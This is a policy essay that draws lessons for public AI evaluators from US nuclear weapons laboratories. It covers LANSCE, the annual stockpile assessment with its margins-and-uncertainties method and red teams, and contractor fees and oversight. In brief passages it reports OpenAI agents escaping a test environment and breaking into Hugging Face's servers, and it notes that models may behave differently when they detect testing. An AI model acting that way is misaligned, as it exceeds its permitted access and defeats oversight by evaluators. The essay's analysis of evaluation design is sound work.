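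The LANSCE accelerator cost $57 million and reached full power in June 1972, when it was the most powerful linear accelerator in the world. For more than two decades the government's civilian physics office paid for it, and it served mainly as a physics facility with about 1,000 users a year, according to LANSCE's *History*. In the mid-1990s, after nuclear testing had stopped, veterans of the accelerator found a way to use its protons to film the inside of an explosion, which let weapons scientists check their computer models against real detonations of conventional explosives. The laboratory says even the early results affected decisions about the stockpile. In 1996 DOE's weapons program began to share responsibility for the accelerator, which was still running fifty years after it opened.

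This is good evidence that drift can be useful, but it comes from the laboratory itself and concerns one of its successes. Nobody planned the new use in 1962. Meanwhile, the government had to maintain a complicated machine for decades, and keeping it working now takes more than 500 people. A fair test would also count projects like the Los Alamos nuclear rocket. The president's science advisers cut it back because it lacked a clear mission, and it ended in 1973 without a flight, although some of its technology was put to other uses.

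The two readings also overlap. Rosen said openly that the laboratory needed something major in nuclear science, both to support the weapons program and to keep the prestige that attracted good people. An outsider in 1972 could not have known whether the accelerator would ever be much use to the weapons program, and a sponsor deciding whether to allow an AI institution a similar project would face the same uncertainty.

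### The trouble with studying survivors

All six of Westwick's laboratories still exist. Hallonsten and Heinze set out to explain why no national laboratory in the United States or Germany had ever closed, so all their cases survived too. They acknowledge that researchers also need to study "failed" laboratories. They left out the weapons laboratories, whose work is secret. Such histories can show how a particular laboratory got through a crisis, but not that its special machine or its supporters in Congress saved it, because laboratories that closed may have had these too.

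At least one national laboratory has closed, the Superconducting Super Collider Laboratory in Texas. The Office of Technology Assessment counted it among DOE's laboratories in 1993, but the government canceled the project that year, before its accelerator, which would have been unique, was finished. Hallonsten and Heinze treat this as an exceptional case of a canceled project, so they say that no laboratory has closed. Hoddeson thinks that tension between regional and national interests contributed to the cancellation. Rivalry, which had led the country to have two laboratories for designing bombs, may therefore have also helped to end the collider project.

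The number of federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) reached 74 in 1969, according to the Federation of American Scientists. There are now 41, so at least 33 have closed, merged or changed status. Comparing those centers with the survivors would be a better way to find out what makes a technical institution last than studying the survivors alone.

### A recurring duty or a unique facility

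Los Alamos had a customer that repeatedly needed its judgement, and SLAC had a machine that new users wanted when earlier users left. A public AI body with neither would have to rely on goodwill in Congress, which the 1990s suggest can disappear quickly.

An AI evaluator could plausibly have a recurring duty, because companies keep releasing new models. But officials can easily ignore a voluntary test of an AI model, while a president who gives up nuclear testing depends on the weapons laboratories. The evaluator's duty would be more secure if some government decision had to wait for its results. A recurring duty would also bring the problem that the Los Alamos leaders described in 1946. Staff who must test every new model on a deadline may have little time to invent better tests, so the institution would have to reserve some people and computers for that work.

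A unique facility is a less promising basis for an AI institution than it was for SLAC. An accelerator's tunnel, shielding and magnets can stay useful for decades, but computers age much faster. Oak Ridge National Laboratory once listed Titan, "the world's fastest supercomputer", among its unique facilities. Titan took that title in November 2012, lost it to a Chinese machine the following June, and shut down in 2019. A laboratory's building, power supply and experienced staff can outlast any one computer, as can an evaluator's secure access to companies' models and its records of earlier tests. But a public institution that built AI models and depended on having the best hardware would need Congress to buy it a new machine every few years.

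## A legal procedure: the laboratory directors' yearly judgement on nuclear weapons

The annual stockpile assessment, the recurring duty that makes the weapons laboratories so hard to close, is precisely defined by law. The three directors must judge the condition of the weapons and state whether the United States needs to explode one underground to settle any doubt. The assessment is a useful model for AI testing because it requires particular experts to give elected officials an opinion the officials may not want to hear.

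### From a presidential promise to a law

Three years after the United States stopped explosive tests, President Bill Clinton decided to seek a treaty banning every nuclear explosion, however small. In *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, Clinton (1995) said that the energy secretary and the laboratory directors had assured him they could maintain the weapons without testing. In case they were wrong, he announced a yearly certification of the stockpile and set a condition for joining the treaty. Under this condition, which became known as Safeguard F, he would be prepared to invoke the treaty's "supreme national interests" clause and test if the Secretaries of Energy and Defense told him they could no longer certify an essential weapon with high confidence.

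The assessment therefore began as reassurance that somebody would speak up if giving up testing was becoming a mistake. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the United States kept its moratorium and its yearly assessment. President George W. Bush reaffirmed the procedure in 2001, and Congress made it law in 2002, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a review by Congress's auditors.

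Until 2025, the law was section 2525 of Title 50 of the US Code. Congress then repealed that section and moved the duty to section 6117 of Title 10, which covers the armed forces. PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* reproduces the current text.

A laboratory director certifies a weapon once, when it first meets its military requirements, and then assesses every year whether it still meets them. Politicians still call the yearly assessment "certification", but the laboratories use that word for the initial decision.

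### The work behind the letters

GAO read the main reports from the 2005 and 2006 assessments and interviewed the people who wrote and used them. Each assessment took about 14 months, so the next began before it had finished. Each produced seven kinds of report on a stockpile of nine weapon types.

Staff first pick weapons at random from the stockpile, take them apart and inspect them. They test some parts in laboratories and fly mock weapons under realistic conditions. If something looks wrong, the laboratory opens a "significant finding investigation" to establish what caused the problem, how widespread it is and whether it matters. In 2025 at least one weapon of every type went through the Pantex plant in Texas for this examination, according to Sandia Lab News' *Labs Director ‘absolutely confident in the stockpile’* (2025). Sandia has also built a machine, the "superfuge", that applies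 acceleration, spin, vibration and shock together, because hardware reacts differently to the combination than to each alone.

None of this shows how the nuclear explosion itself would unfold, so physicists at Los Alamos and Livermore simulate it on supercomputers. They check the simulations against records of old underground tests and revise them when new experiments produce better data. Staff then write a technical report on each weapon type, giving the expected yield (the energy of the explosion), the factors that could change it, and the remaining uncertainty. Sandia combines the figures for nuclear and nonnuclear parts into a single probability that the weapon would work as intended.

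Dozens of scientists and engineers write or review each report, which goes through three to five drafts. NNSA officials comment on its accuracy. They also instruct the laboratories not to use the reports to lobby for particular upgrades, facilities or technologies, so they evidently know that the laboratories might be tempted.

### Margins and uncertainties

The laboratories began developing a common way to judge performance in 2001. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), an earlier review devoted to this method, called on NNSA to refine it and manage it better. The method's name is quantification of margins and uncertainties. Scientists list the factors that a weapon most depends on, and for each one they estimate two numbers:

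- The margin, *M*, is the distance between the value they expect and the value at which the weapon would fail.
- The uncertainty, *U*, is how far wrong their estimate of that distance could be.

A component passes comfortably when *M* is well above *U*. If the two are about equal, the true value could be at the point of failure.

The point of failure matters in a hydrogen bomb. Conventional explosives compress a plutonium core, called the pit, and start a nuclear explosion in the first part of the bomb, the primary. This explosion sets off the second part, which supplies most of the energy in a large bomb. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*, the second part fails completely if the primary produces too little energy.

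Suppose that a primary must produce at least 6 units of energy. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Expected energy | Minimum needed | *M* | *U* | *M* ÷ *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When new | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Thirty years later | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| After experiments on old parts | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

After thirty years the parts have deteriorated a little, and scientists are also less sure how such old parts behave. The weapon would probably still work, but the laboratory director could not be confident that it would. New experiments then reduce the uncertainty, and the weapon passes again without any change to the weapon itself. Replacing the old parts might also have solved the problem, by increasing the margin. Much of the laboratories' spending on experiments in effect goes towards reducing *U*.

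The ratio is less objective than it looks. Suppose the uncertainty of 1.0 for the new weapon comes from two possible errors, of 0.6 and 0.8. If the errors are independent, the usual way to combine them is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0. If the same cause could push both errors in the same direction, it is safer to add them, which gives 1.4 and cuts the ratio from 3.0 to 2.1. A reader who sees only the final ratio would not know that somebody had to choose between the two methods.

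AI tests rarely yield either number. To calculate a margin, the testers would need to know where failure begins. Physics determines how much energy the second part of a bomb needs, but there is no known score on a biology test at which an AI model becomes dangerous. Whether a model is dangerous depends on who is using it, what else they have and which safeguards are in place. A government could set its own limit, but *M* would then measure the distance to that limit, which might be far from the point at which the model becomes dangerous.

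The uncertainty, *U*, is no easier to estimate. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 2 out of 100 dangerous requests. By ordinary statistics, the true failure rate for requests of the same kind is probably between about 0.2% and 7%. But an attacker would keep trying until a request worked, rather than pick requests at random, and might use tools the testers never used. The model might also behave differently if it could tell it was being tested. There is no standard way to account for these possibilities in a value for *U*. The weapons laboratories have unknowns too, but they can check their calculations against real explosions of closely related designs, whereas last year's AI model may be a poor guide to this year's.

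### Red teams and rival laboratories

Each director must appoint a red team, a group of experts who challenge the laboratory's conclusions. It must include people from both other weapons laboratories. The team reports to the director, who can reject its findings but must summarize and discuss them in the official report.

GAO found that red team members could interview employees without telling management first. Some members were retired, which laboratory officials thought made them more independent. However, the teams had no budgets of their own and could not run experiments or collect data, so they depended on the laboratory for evidence. At Livermore and Sandia, the team's findings went to a fairly wide group of staff, while at Los Alamos they went to the director and senior weapons managers.

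Los Alamos and Livermore also check each other's work more directly. Each comments on the other's drafts, and in 2006 their staffs began briefing both directors together. The current law also lets NNSA create a "dual validation team", in which experts from one design laboratory evaluate a warhead that the other is responsible for. The team is entitled to all the inspection and underground test data, and must do its own calculations and pursue its own experiments. This fixes the main weakness of the red teams, but NNSA does not have to create a dual validation team.

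The old rivalry between the two laboratories is useful here because a Livermore physicist knows enough to find a mistake in a Los Alamos design and has little reason to be embarrassed by it. The physicist needs to see the data to do this, so another section of the law on PolicyRisk requires NNSA's plan for the stockpile to include ways to give every weapons laboratory "full and complete access to all weapons data".

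The commander of US Strategic Command, who is responsible for the nuclear forces, makes a separate judgement. He or she relies on a panel of experts that meets the laboratories, NNSA and the armed services for about a week each year. The panel writes its own report and points out where it disagrees with the laboratories. But its members have mostly worked for the laboratories, the armed services or large defense contractors, so they are not complete outsiders.

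### What the directors must write and who receives it

By December 1 each director must send a report to the energy secretary and the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Energy and Defense Departments, and the commander must send one to the council and the defense secretary. The directors and the commander must each say whether any underground test is necessary and, if so, which one and why no alternative would work. They must also identify tests that might be valuable but aren't necessary, and say whether the country is ready to conduct them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the United States maintains the ability to resume testing within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision.

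The directors also have to judge whether their scientific tools are good enough and summarize any open investigations. They must also report anything that harms their ability to make an accurate assessment, such as missing data. In GAO's account of the original law, this duty applied only to the commander, but the current text applies it to the directors too.

The two secretaries must pass the reports to the President by February 1 "without change", though they may add comments and their own conclusions. The President has until March 15 to send everything to Congress. If he does not, the directors and the commander must brief the congressional defense committees by March 30, so a president cannot keep Congress from hearing about the reports by doing nothing.

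GAO's best evidence that disagreement remains after the procedure comes from the 2005 assessment. The council's summary showed that the Los Alamos and Livermore directors disagreed about whether their scientific tools were adequate, and that the directors and the commander disagreed about the long-term need for testing. The summary took more than five months to prepare. Some NNSA and laboratory officials doubted that it was worth the time, although congressional staff liked being able to compare years.

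Officials told GAO that if a problem suddenly seemed to require a test, they would tell the secretaries, the President and Congress at once rather than use the assessment to report it. Before recommending a test, they would consider replacing parts, retiring some of the weapons or relaxing a military requirement. GAO did not check whether the directors' judgements were right, because the House subcommittee that requested the review had asked only how the process worked.

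### The latest public record

The reports are secret, so the public learns their conclusions from what officials choose to say. Sandia's director, Laura McGill, signed her first letter on September 22, 2025, and told Sandia Lab News that she was "absolutely confident in the stockpile". A few weeks later, President Donald Trump announced in a social media post that the United States would resume testing because of other countries' programs. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) observed that it would be surprising if anything had changed radically in those weeks.

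Officials have since repeated that the weapons do not need testing. Admiral Richard Correll, the nominee to command US nuclear forces, told senators that he saw no need for warhead tests (Navy Times, *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*, 2026). At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on May 13, Senator Jack Reed said that for 25 consecutive years the directors had found no technical need to test (transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy and National Nuclear Security*, 2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright agreed at the same hearing that the arsenal was reliable, but said the President might have "other reasons" for a test, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. The trade publication ExchangeMonitor's *Wright* (2026) gives a similar account. The directors' next reports were due on December 1, 2026.

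The assessment cannot stop a president who wants to test a nuclear weapon. But because the directors' conclusion was on record, Wright could not easily claim that doubts about the weapons made a test necessary. A non-binding official judgement on AI models could be similarly useful, because it would make political decisions harder to present as technical ones.

### Judging their own weapons

The laboratories judge weapons that they designed and that the government pays them to maintain, which could bias them in either direction. A director who reported a fatal flaw might have to admit that the laboratory had made a mistake and that its expensive program for maintaining weapons without tests had failed. But a director who kept finding smaller problems could help justify new buildings and replacement warheads. Red teams and rival laboratories are only a partial safeguard, because their members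 belong to the same small profession and may share its assumptions.

Outside review offers some help. In 2006 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, examined how quickly plutonium pits deteriorate. Plutonium's radioactivity gradually damages the metal, so an old pit might no longer work properly. In a passage quoted by the campaign group SRS Watch, JASON concluded that plutonium aging would not limit the life of most types of primary for at least 100 years, and that there were clear remedies for the rest. This weakened one argument for replacing pits soon, which suggests that JASON was not simply telling its sponsor what it wanted to hear.

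The later history is less encouraging. Congress asked for a new study, but it was too large for JASON to complete in one summer, so JASON (2019) first produced a two-page letter on what had changed since 2006. In it, JASON urged the government to start making pits again as quickly as possible while continuing to study aging. NNSA used the letter as part of its case for new pit production, according to Arms Control Today's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*. NNSA's working estimate for one pit factory, at Savannah River in South Carolina, is $25 billion.

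The fuller study, JASON (2026), is dated March 25. It defines a pit's lifetime as the point at which aging causes an unacceptable loss of margin, the same *M* that the laboratories calculate. JASON found that plutonium in the existing weapons was "aging slowly" and that the changes did not cast doubt on the weapons' current performance, according to the Santa Fe New Mexican's *Plutonium aging in U.S. nuclear arsenal not affecting weapons’ performance, study finds* (2026). But JASON noted that NNSA had been observing some effects of aging since 2010.

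The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of NNSA's pit plans, requested the study's unclassified summary under the Freedom of Information Act. NNSA blacked out all of it, the group reported in July in *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026). The Department of Energy published the summary in August. *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), also from the group, argued that the findings cast doubt on the urgency of making new pits. The summary does not settle whether new pits are urgent, because the government may want them for other reasons, such as new warheads.

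JASON is therefore a useful check on one technical question, but it does not review the whole assessment each year. According to PolicyRisk, the law on future plutonium research requires NNSA only to try to arrange a JASON assessment by 2030. For a stronger outside check, an AI institution would have to give its reviewers a regular schedule and a right to publish.

### Requirements for an AI version

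An AI version would need a named person to sign the judgement. For a nuclear weapon, the signer is the head of the laboratory that knows it best. For a commercial AI model, the signer could be someone at the company that made it, or the head of a public evaluator such as CAISI, who would be more independent but less well informed. Requiring a letter from each may be sensible, much as the laboratory directors and the military commander write separately. Both could answer a narrow question adapted from the nuclear law: what further test would settle the remaining doubts about this model, and what is preventing that test?

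The public signatory would need guaranteed access, which CAISI's voluntary agreements do not provide. A law could give an evaluator the right to examine a model's inner workings, the company's own test results and its records of serious incidents. The evaluator should also have to report when it could not see enough to reach a judgement, because readers might otherwise assume that a model is safe when no problems are reported.

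A second team should check the first team's work, with enough computing power and staff to run its own tests. GAO's account of the red teams shows how little a review team can do without these resources. The closest equivalent to Livermore checking Los Alamos would be one AI company examining another's model, but the reviewers would learn a competitor's secrets and could profit from a damaging report. A second public laboratory would avoid both problems, if it could recruit good enough people.

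A fixed date is valuable because the signatory does not have to decide whether a worry is serious enough to raise. Everyone expects the report and would notice if it were missing. But the 14-month nuclear cycle would be much too slow for AI, because companies can release several models in that time. A yearly report could cover general trends, with a shorter one before each major release and a separate route for emergencies, like the one nuclear officials described to GAO.

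Finally, the report would have to reach elected officials unaltered. A cabinet secretary could comment on it but not edit it, and the person who signed it would brief Congress if the White House failed to send it. Most nuclear weapons data must stay secret, but much of an AI assessment could be public, with a restricted annex for dangerous details and trade secrets.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Safety researchers at AI companies have no legal duty like the directors'. Whistleblower laws may protect some people who choose to report a danger, but they don't require anyone to report every year or guarantee that Congress hears from them.

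On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what they had done.

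The researchers accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

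These accounts do not establish who was right. A company can have good reasons to restrict sensitive information, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while doing useful safety work. The weapons laboratories also have strict secrecy rules, but the law specifies what their directors must report, to whom and by when, and what the red teams are supposed to challenge. OpenAI decided what its staff could share with METR, investigated whether they had broken its rules, and chose the penalty.

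## Audits and commissions: what contractor management and federal oversight cost

A weapons laboratory has many obligations to the government besides its yearly letter on nuclear weapons. DOE reviews laboratories' pay plans, tests their guards, audits their software purchases and grades their managers. It also pays the operating contractor a fee. More than 50 commissions, panels and studies examined these arrangements in the four decades to 2015. They mostly made the same complaints, and none led to the thorough reform they recommended.

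### Who did the reviewing

Two of the largest reviews came out within a year of each other. The first, in November 2014, covered NNSA and the weapons laboratories. Its chairmen were Norman Augustine, a former head of the defense company Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded US nuclear forces. Mies (2016), in *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, summarized the panel's 19 recommendations for a House committee. The boldest was to fold NNSA, which Congress had made partly independent, back into DOE and make the energy secretary clearly responsible for its work. According to the opening statement at a 2014 U.S. House of Representatives hearing, Congress had called the system "broken" when it created the panel, so a favorable verdict was unlikely.

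The second review, by the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories (2015), covered all 17 laboratories. Its main volume (Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues, 2015) drew on visits to every laboratory, interviews and many earlier reports. The commission also asked each laboratory to list every inspection and audit it had undergone in fiscal year 2014.

The two groups overlapped. Augustine sat on both, and Lockheed Martin was running Sandia for a fee at the time. Two other members of the 2015 commission headed the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the Aerospace Corporation, which the commission used as examples of lighter oversight. The energy secretary then asked Mies and another 2015 commissioner to judge how well DOE was responding to the two reports. DOE paid for a later National Academies report, *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise*, whose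 panel included retirees from all three weapons laboratories and a co-chair of the 2015 commission. These people knew the laboratories well, but their agreement that DOE interferes too much is weaker evidence than the same finding from several unconnected groups would be.

### Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore under new operators

AT&T ran Sandia from 1949 to 1993 without a fee, after President Harry Truman asked it to do the job as a public service. The University of California ran Los Alamos and Livermore for a small fee. Martin Marietta, which soon became part of Lockheed Martin, took over Sandia in 1993. In 2006 and 2007, partnerships between the university and private companies, including the engineering firm Bechtel, took over Los Alamos and Livermore.

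By 2015 all three operators could earn substantial fees, depending on how well DOE thought they had done that year. Glauthier and colleagues give the most that each could earn:

| | Earlier operator | Earlier fee | Maximum fee by 2015, $ million | As a share of DOE funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | AT&T | None | 28.1 | 1.56% |
| Los Alamos | University of California | Small | 63.4 | 3.17% |
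| Livermore | University of California | Small | 45.9 | 3.83% |

The average across DOE's laboratories was 1.76%. If Los Alamos and Livermore had paid at Sandia's rate, their combined maximum fees would have been about $59 million a year lower.

The new partnerships brought other costs. The company at Los Alamos had to pay New Mexico a tax on its receipts, from which the university had been exempt. DOE reimbursed the company, so federal research money in effect went to the state. Employees moved from the university's pension plan to new company plans, and later recruits got retirement savings accounts instead of a guaranteed pension.

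A matching improvement is hard to find. Serious lapses at Los Alamos under the university helped persuade the government to seek bids, and the lab had another under the partnership. In 2014 a drum of nuclear waste packed at Los Alamos burst in an underground repository. DOE cut the contractor's fee for the year to $6.25 million out of a possible $63 million, citing a "First Degree" performance failure, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Nuclear Contractor's Award Fee Slashed by 90 Percent* (2015). In 2018 DOE gave the contract to a new partnership, which again included the University of California.

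In a 2009 policy statement that Gallo quotes, DOE said the new contractors brought in by competition had in most cases not outperformed the old ones overall, and that any improvements might have happened anyway. On science, Mies told Congress that mutual trust had given way to an arm's-length relationship, causing a "significant loss" in what the laboratories contributed, but he gave no measure of the loss. The end of the Cold War, the creation of NNSA and the change of contractors all happened within about fifteen years, so nobody can say how much of the damage came from the fees.

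Reviewers agree more firmly about how the fees affected daily management. DOE had to write a list of goals each year and collect evidence of whether the contractor met them. The 2014 panel found that this created a government bureaucracy to track the fee, and that contractors built a matching one to justify earning it, according to Exchange Monitor's *Governance Panel Calls for NNSA Move Back Under DOE*. *Evolving the Nuclear Security Enterprise*, an internal NNSA review by Barela, Ho and colleagues (2022), reached a similar conclusion after interviews with more than 250 people, mostly senior federal and contractor staff. Interviewees said the fee motivated neither the workforce nor the top managers. Leaders at every site but one also said that the parent companies brought no substantial or lasting benefit. The only advantage the reviewers found was that fees attracted many more bidders.

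All three reviews recommended a fixed fee. NASA switched to one at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, its FFRDC in California, in about 2009, and staff there told the 2015 commission that the change had reduced bureaucracy. The laboratory still has a reason to do well, because NASA can raise or cut its research funding. But under a fixed fee, DOE could not have imposed its $57 million penalty on the Los Alamos contractor. It would have had to rely on threatening to replace the contractor, and replacing a contractor is slow and expensive.

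A competition for a laboratory contract took about 18 months of DOE staff time, by the department's 2009 estimate, and each bidder spent $3 million to $5 million. Barela and colleagues add that 70 to 120 senior people at each site must leave or reapply for their jobs when a contract ends, so the managers just below them turn down promotions as the date approaches. The competition and handover take up the leaders' attention for about two years. NNSA had been offering extensions of only a year or two, which staff took as a sign that a competition was coming however well they performed. The reviewers wanted five-year extensions for contractors that did well.

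It is unclear whether competitions save enough to justify this. In 2013 NNSA awarded a $22 billion contract for two weapons plants and said the contract would cut costs. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2015) found that NNSA's reports to Congress on the costs and benefits of such competitions needed to be clearer and more complete.

### How the checks pile up

In fiscal year 2014, Livermore underwent 324 outside assessments, about 200 of them by its DOE site office, not counting more than 1,000 shorter walkthroughs. Los Alamos had 116, although it is larger and works with plutonium, so danger alone cannot explain the difference. The commission thought it was partly due to how much each site office trusted the laboratory's own checks.

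The commission also asked laboratories outside DOE for their figures. The last column here divides the number of assessments by the budget:

| | Budget, $ million | Outside assessments, 2014 | Per $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DOE laboratories** | | | |
| Ames | 36 | 12 | 33 |
| Princeton Plasma Physics | 81 | 27 | 33 |
| Brookhaven | 770 | 69 | 9.0 |
| Idaho | 1,300 | 37 | 2.8 |
| Sandia | 2,500 | 120 | 4.8 |
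| **Other laboratories** | | | |
| Draper | 491 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics | 510 | 15 | 2.9 |
| Aerospace Corporation | 890 | 3 | 0.3 |
| MIT Lincoln | 952 | 72 | 7.6 |
| Jet Propulsion | 1,670 | 23 | 1.4 |

The commission concluded that the DOE laboratories generally had more assessments than laboratories outside the department. But Lincoln Laboratory, which works for the Defense Department, had more for its size than Sandia or Idaho, and none of the non-DOE laboratories looks after nuclear weapons. The sites also counted assessments differently. The figures for Ames and Princeton may matter most for an AI institution, which would probably start small. Each outside body that assesses a laboratory has its own reasons to visit, however little the laboratory spends, and Ames had one assessment a month on a budget of $36 million.

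Some oversight of the labs is repetitive. Idaho showed the commission that four separate programs, for safety, quality, financial controls and general management, each required the lab to assess much the same things. GAO, DOE's Inspector General and an NNSA finance office all examined Sandia's work for outside customers within a year. None reported a serious problem.

Glauthier and colleagues also describe an accumulation of approvals, in which almost anyone in the chain can block a decision but only the person at the top can approve it, and each level adds its own margin of safety. Inspectors from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency, publish one-page weekly updates on the sites they watch. Laboratories sometimes treat remarks in these updates as formal recommendations for fear of being out of compliance.

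Congress and DOE also divide up the money. In 2014 they split the single appropriation for nuclear weapons into 70 programs and projects, then split those into 321 accounting codes, and split those into 1,278 separate budgets at individual sites. NNSA could move modest sums between the main categories by itself, but larger transfers needed approval from Congress, which took three to six months.

The cost of all this is harder to establish because few laboratories record the hours they spend on it. Livermore estimated that its internal assessments took 345,000 hours in a year, equivalent to roughly 190 people working full time. It put their cost at $32 million, which is a little under 3% of its DOE funding and less than the maximum fee. The laboratory said about 40% of the assessments were compulsory, so it would presumably have done many of the others anyway.

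The burden of individual audits varied enormously. The National Energy Technology Laboratory spent about 1,200 hours on four audits by the Inspector General, less than two months of one person's time for each. A security inspection at Idaho in 2014 cost the laboratory $1.3 million. The inspectors said they would need three weeks and stayed for three months. They asked for 15,000 pages on paper and asked for them again when they arrived. At the end they gave the laboratory two hours to review 200 pages of findings. Idaho says it had already identified every finding itself.

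Stories like this one may give a misleading impression of the whole system. When the commission pressed the laboratories, only four called assessments generally burdensome. Three were the weapons laboratories, and the fourth, Oak Ridge, complained mainly about the Inspector General, who had 39 staff based there. In 2018 the National Academies observed that nobody had systematically weighed the burden of oversight against its value.

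### From checking transactions to checking systems

Since 2002 DOE has tried to inspect less and rely more on the laboratories' own controls. Under the old approach, federal staff reviewed or approved individual purchases, procedures and pieces of work. Each laboratory now runs a contractor assurance system to track its performance and record its problems. DOE checks that the system works and focuses its own inspections on the riskiest activities.

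Pacific Northwest National Laboratory scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplies the two. It gave the risk of an employee being injured while working alone a 2 for likelihood and a 3 for impact, for a score of 6. The DOE site office then scored five factors of its own, such as recent changes and past performance, at 1, 5, 2, 1 and 1, an average of 2. Multiplying 6 by 2 gives 12, which is low for worker safety, where scores went as high as 41, so the site office would inspect higher-scoring risks first.

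This is a sensible way to use a small staff, but it has two weaknesses. The laboratory supplies half of the calculation and can attract less scrutiny by underestimating a risk. Averaging can also hide a warning. The site office had given one factor the highest possible score, 5, but it barely affected the average.

Argonne adopted the new approach in 2010, and its site office then did fewer independent reviews and more joint ones. Some other site offices halved their staff. Brookhaven had many outside assessments but a good relationship with its site office, and its staff did not find the assessments a burden. The weapons laboratories changed less. GAO found that NNSA had not fully worked out how its field offices should use the laboratories' information, and NNSA doubted that the laboratories' systems were reliable enough to replace its own inspections. The 2022 reviewers found that decisions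 about risk had since moved from the sites to headquarters, roughly the opposite of what DOE had intended.

DOE has also tried removing rules from the contract. At SLAC, the Office of Science and the laboratory spent a year going through the contract with 10 to 12 working groups. Afterwards SLAC could hire through Stanford University's personnel system, no longer needed a detailed federal plan for pay rises, and was exempt from some DOE orders. Barela and colleagues report that the discussions were as valuable as the new contract, because each side learned what the other thought the old contract required. They wanted NNSA to do the same. *NNSA report calls for reform of management and ops contracts* (Leone, 2022) reports that the head of NNSA had not decided by October 2022 whether to adopt their recommendations. By February 2023 the agency was setting up teams to plan the changes, according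 to slides by Tilden (2023), one of the review's chairmen.

### The lapses behind the rules

Most of the rules followed something that had gone wrong. In 2000 two computer hard drives went missing at Los Alamos. In 2004 the laboratory mishandled classified data and a laser partly blinded a student. Gallo reports that Los Alamos then closed for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, more than eleven times what Livermore spent on internal assessments in a year. If strict checks prevented even one such shutdown a decade at each weapons laboratory, they might well pay for themselves. The expensive inspection at Idaho was a response to a 2012 break-in at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, where three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the building that holds the plant's uranium.

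Several senators argued against reducing oversight when the 2015 commission presented its findings. The Project On Government Oversight's *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust Less Oversight* reports that Dianne Feinstein objected to "asking for less oversight" when NNSA had underestimated costs by billions of dollars, and that James Lankford pointed to reports of 76 thefts at Los Alamos that year. GAO had already put DOE's contract management on its list of programs at high risk of waste and fraud in the early 1990s. In 2009 it narrowed the listing to major contracts and projects at NNSA and the office that cleans up old nuclear sites. In 2025 GAO noted some progress but still wanted better planning of staff and projects, and closer monitoring of construction costs and delays.

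Glauthier's commission accepted part of this. It said there was "fault on both sides": laboratories hid emerging problems and quietly started new programs, and DOE responded by requiring more milestones and approvals, which gave the laboratories more reason to keep quiet. It objected most to DOE's habit of imposing new rules on all the laboratories after a failure at one.

Audits cannot settle how much oversight is enough. Auditors can count thefts, late buildings and duplicated inspections, but accidents that a rule prevented leave no record. In interviews, scientists and managers recall the forms that delayed experiments, but few of them are in a position to know what those forms prevented. The available evidence is more useful for identifying wasteful kinds of oversight, such as three offices asking the same questions, than for deciding how much oversight there should be.

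### What to settle before an AI laboratory opens

Rules are easier to agree on before a scandal. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a proposal for an FFRDC under the Commerce Department, suggests that the sponsor set the research goals and leave the methods to the laboratory. DOE's contracts rest on the same principle, so an AI contract would need to be much more specific than DOE's to avoid the same result.

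The contract should set a fixed fee rather than tie the fee to yearly targets. This matters especially for an evaluator, because the targets would probably count finished tests and punctual reports, and an evaluator could meet them with shallow testing. The contract should also bar the operating contractor and its parent organizations from owning shares in AI companies or selling services to them. A nonprofit or university would be a safer choice of contractor, though many universities take research money from these companies and would have to disclose it. If the contract offered five-year extensions for good work and stated the grounds for a competition in advance, managers wouldn't have to reapply for their jobs whenever a short extension ran out.

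The contract should then list the decisions the laboratory can make alone. These should include pay, hiring, travel and the purchase of computing time, because companies can settle such things in days. The laboratory could follow state, federal and industry standards for ordinary business, as the 2015 commission recommended for all unclassified work that is not especially hazardous. Strict federal rules would still cover companies' unreleased models, their trade secrets, and tests involving biological weapons or serious cyberattacks. A leak of any of these could harm an AI laboratory as the missing hard drives harmed Los Alamos.

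Penalties should escalate from a warning to closer supervision to loss of the contract, and each should apply only to the laboratory that broke the rules. A rule adopted after an incident could expire after three years unless the sponsor renewed it.

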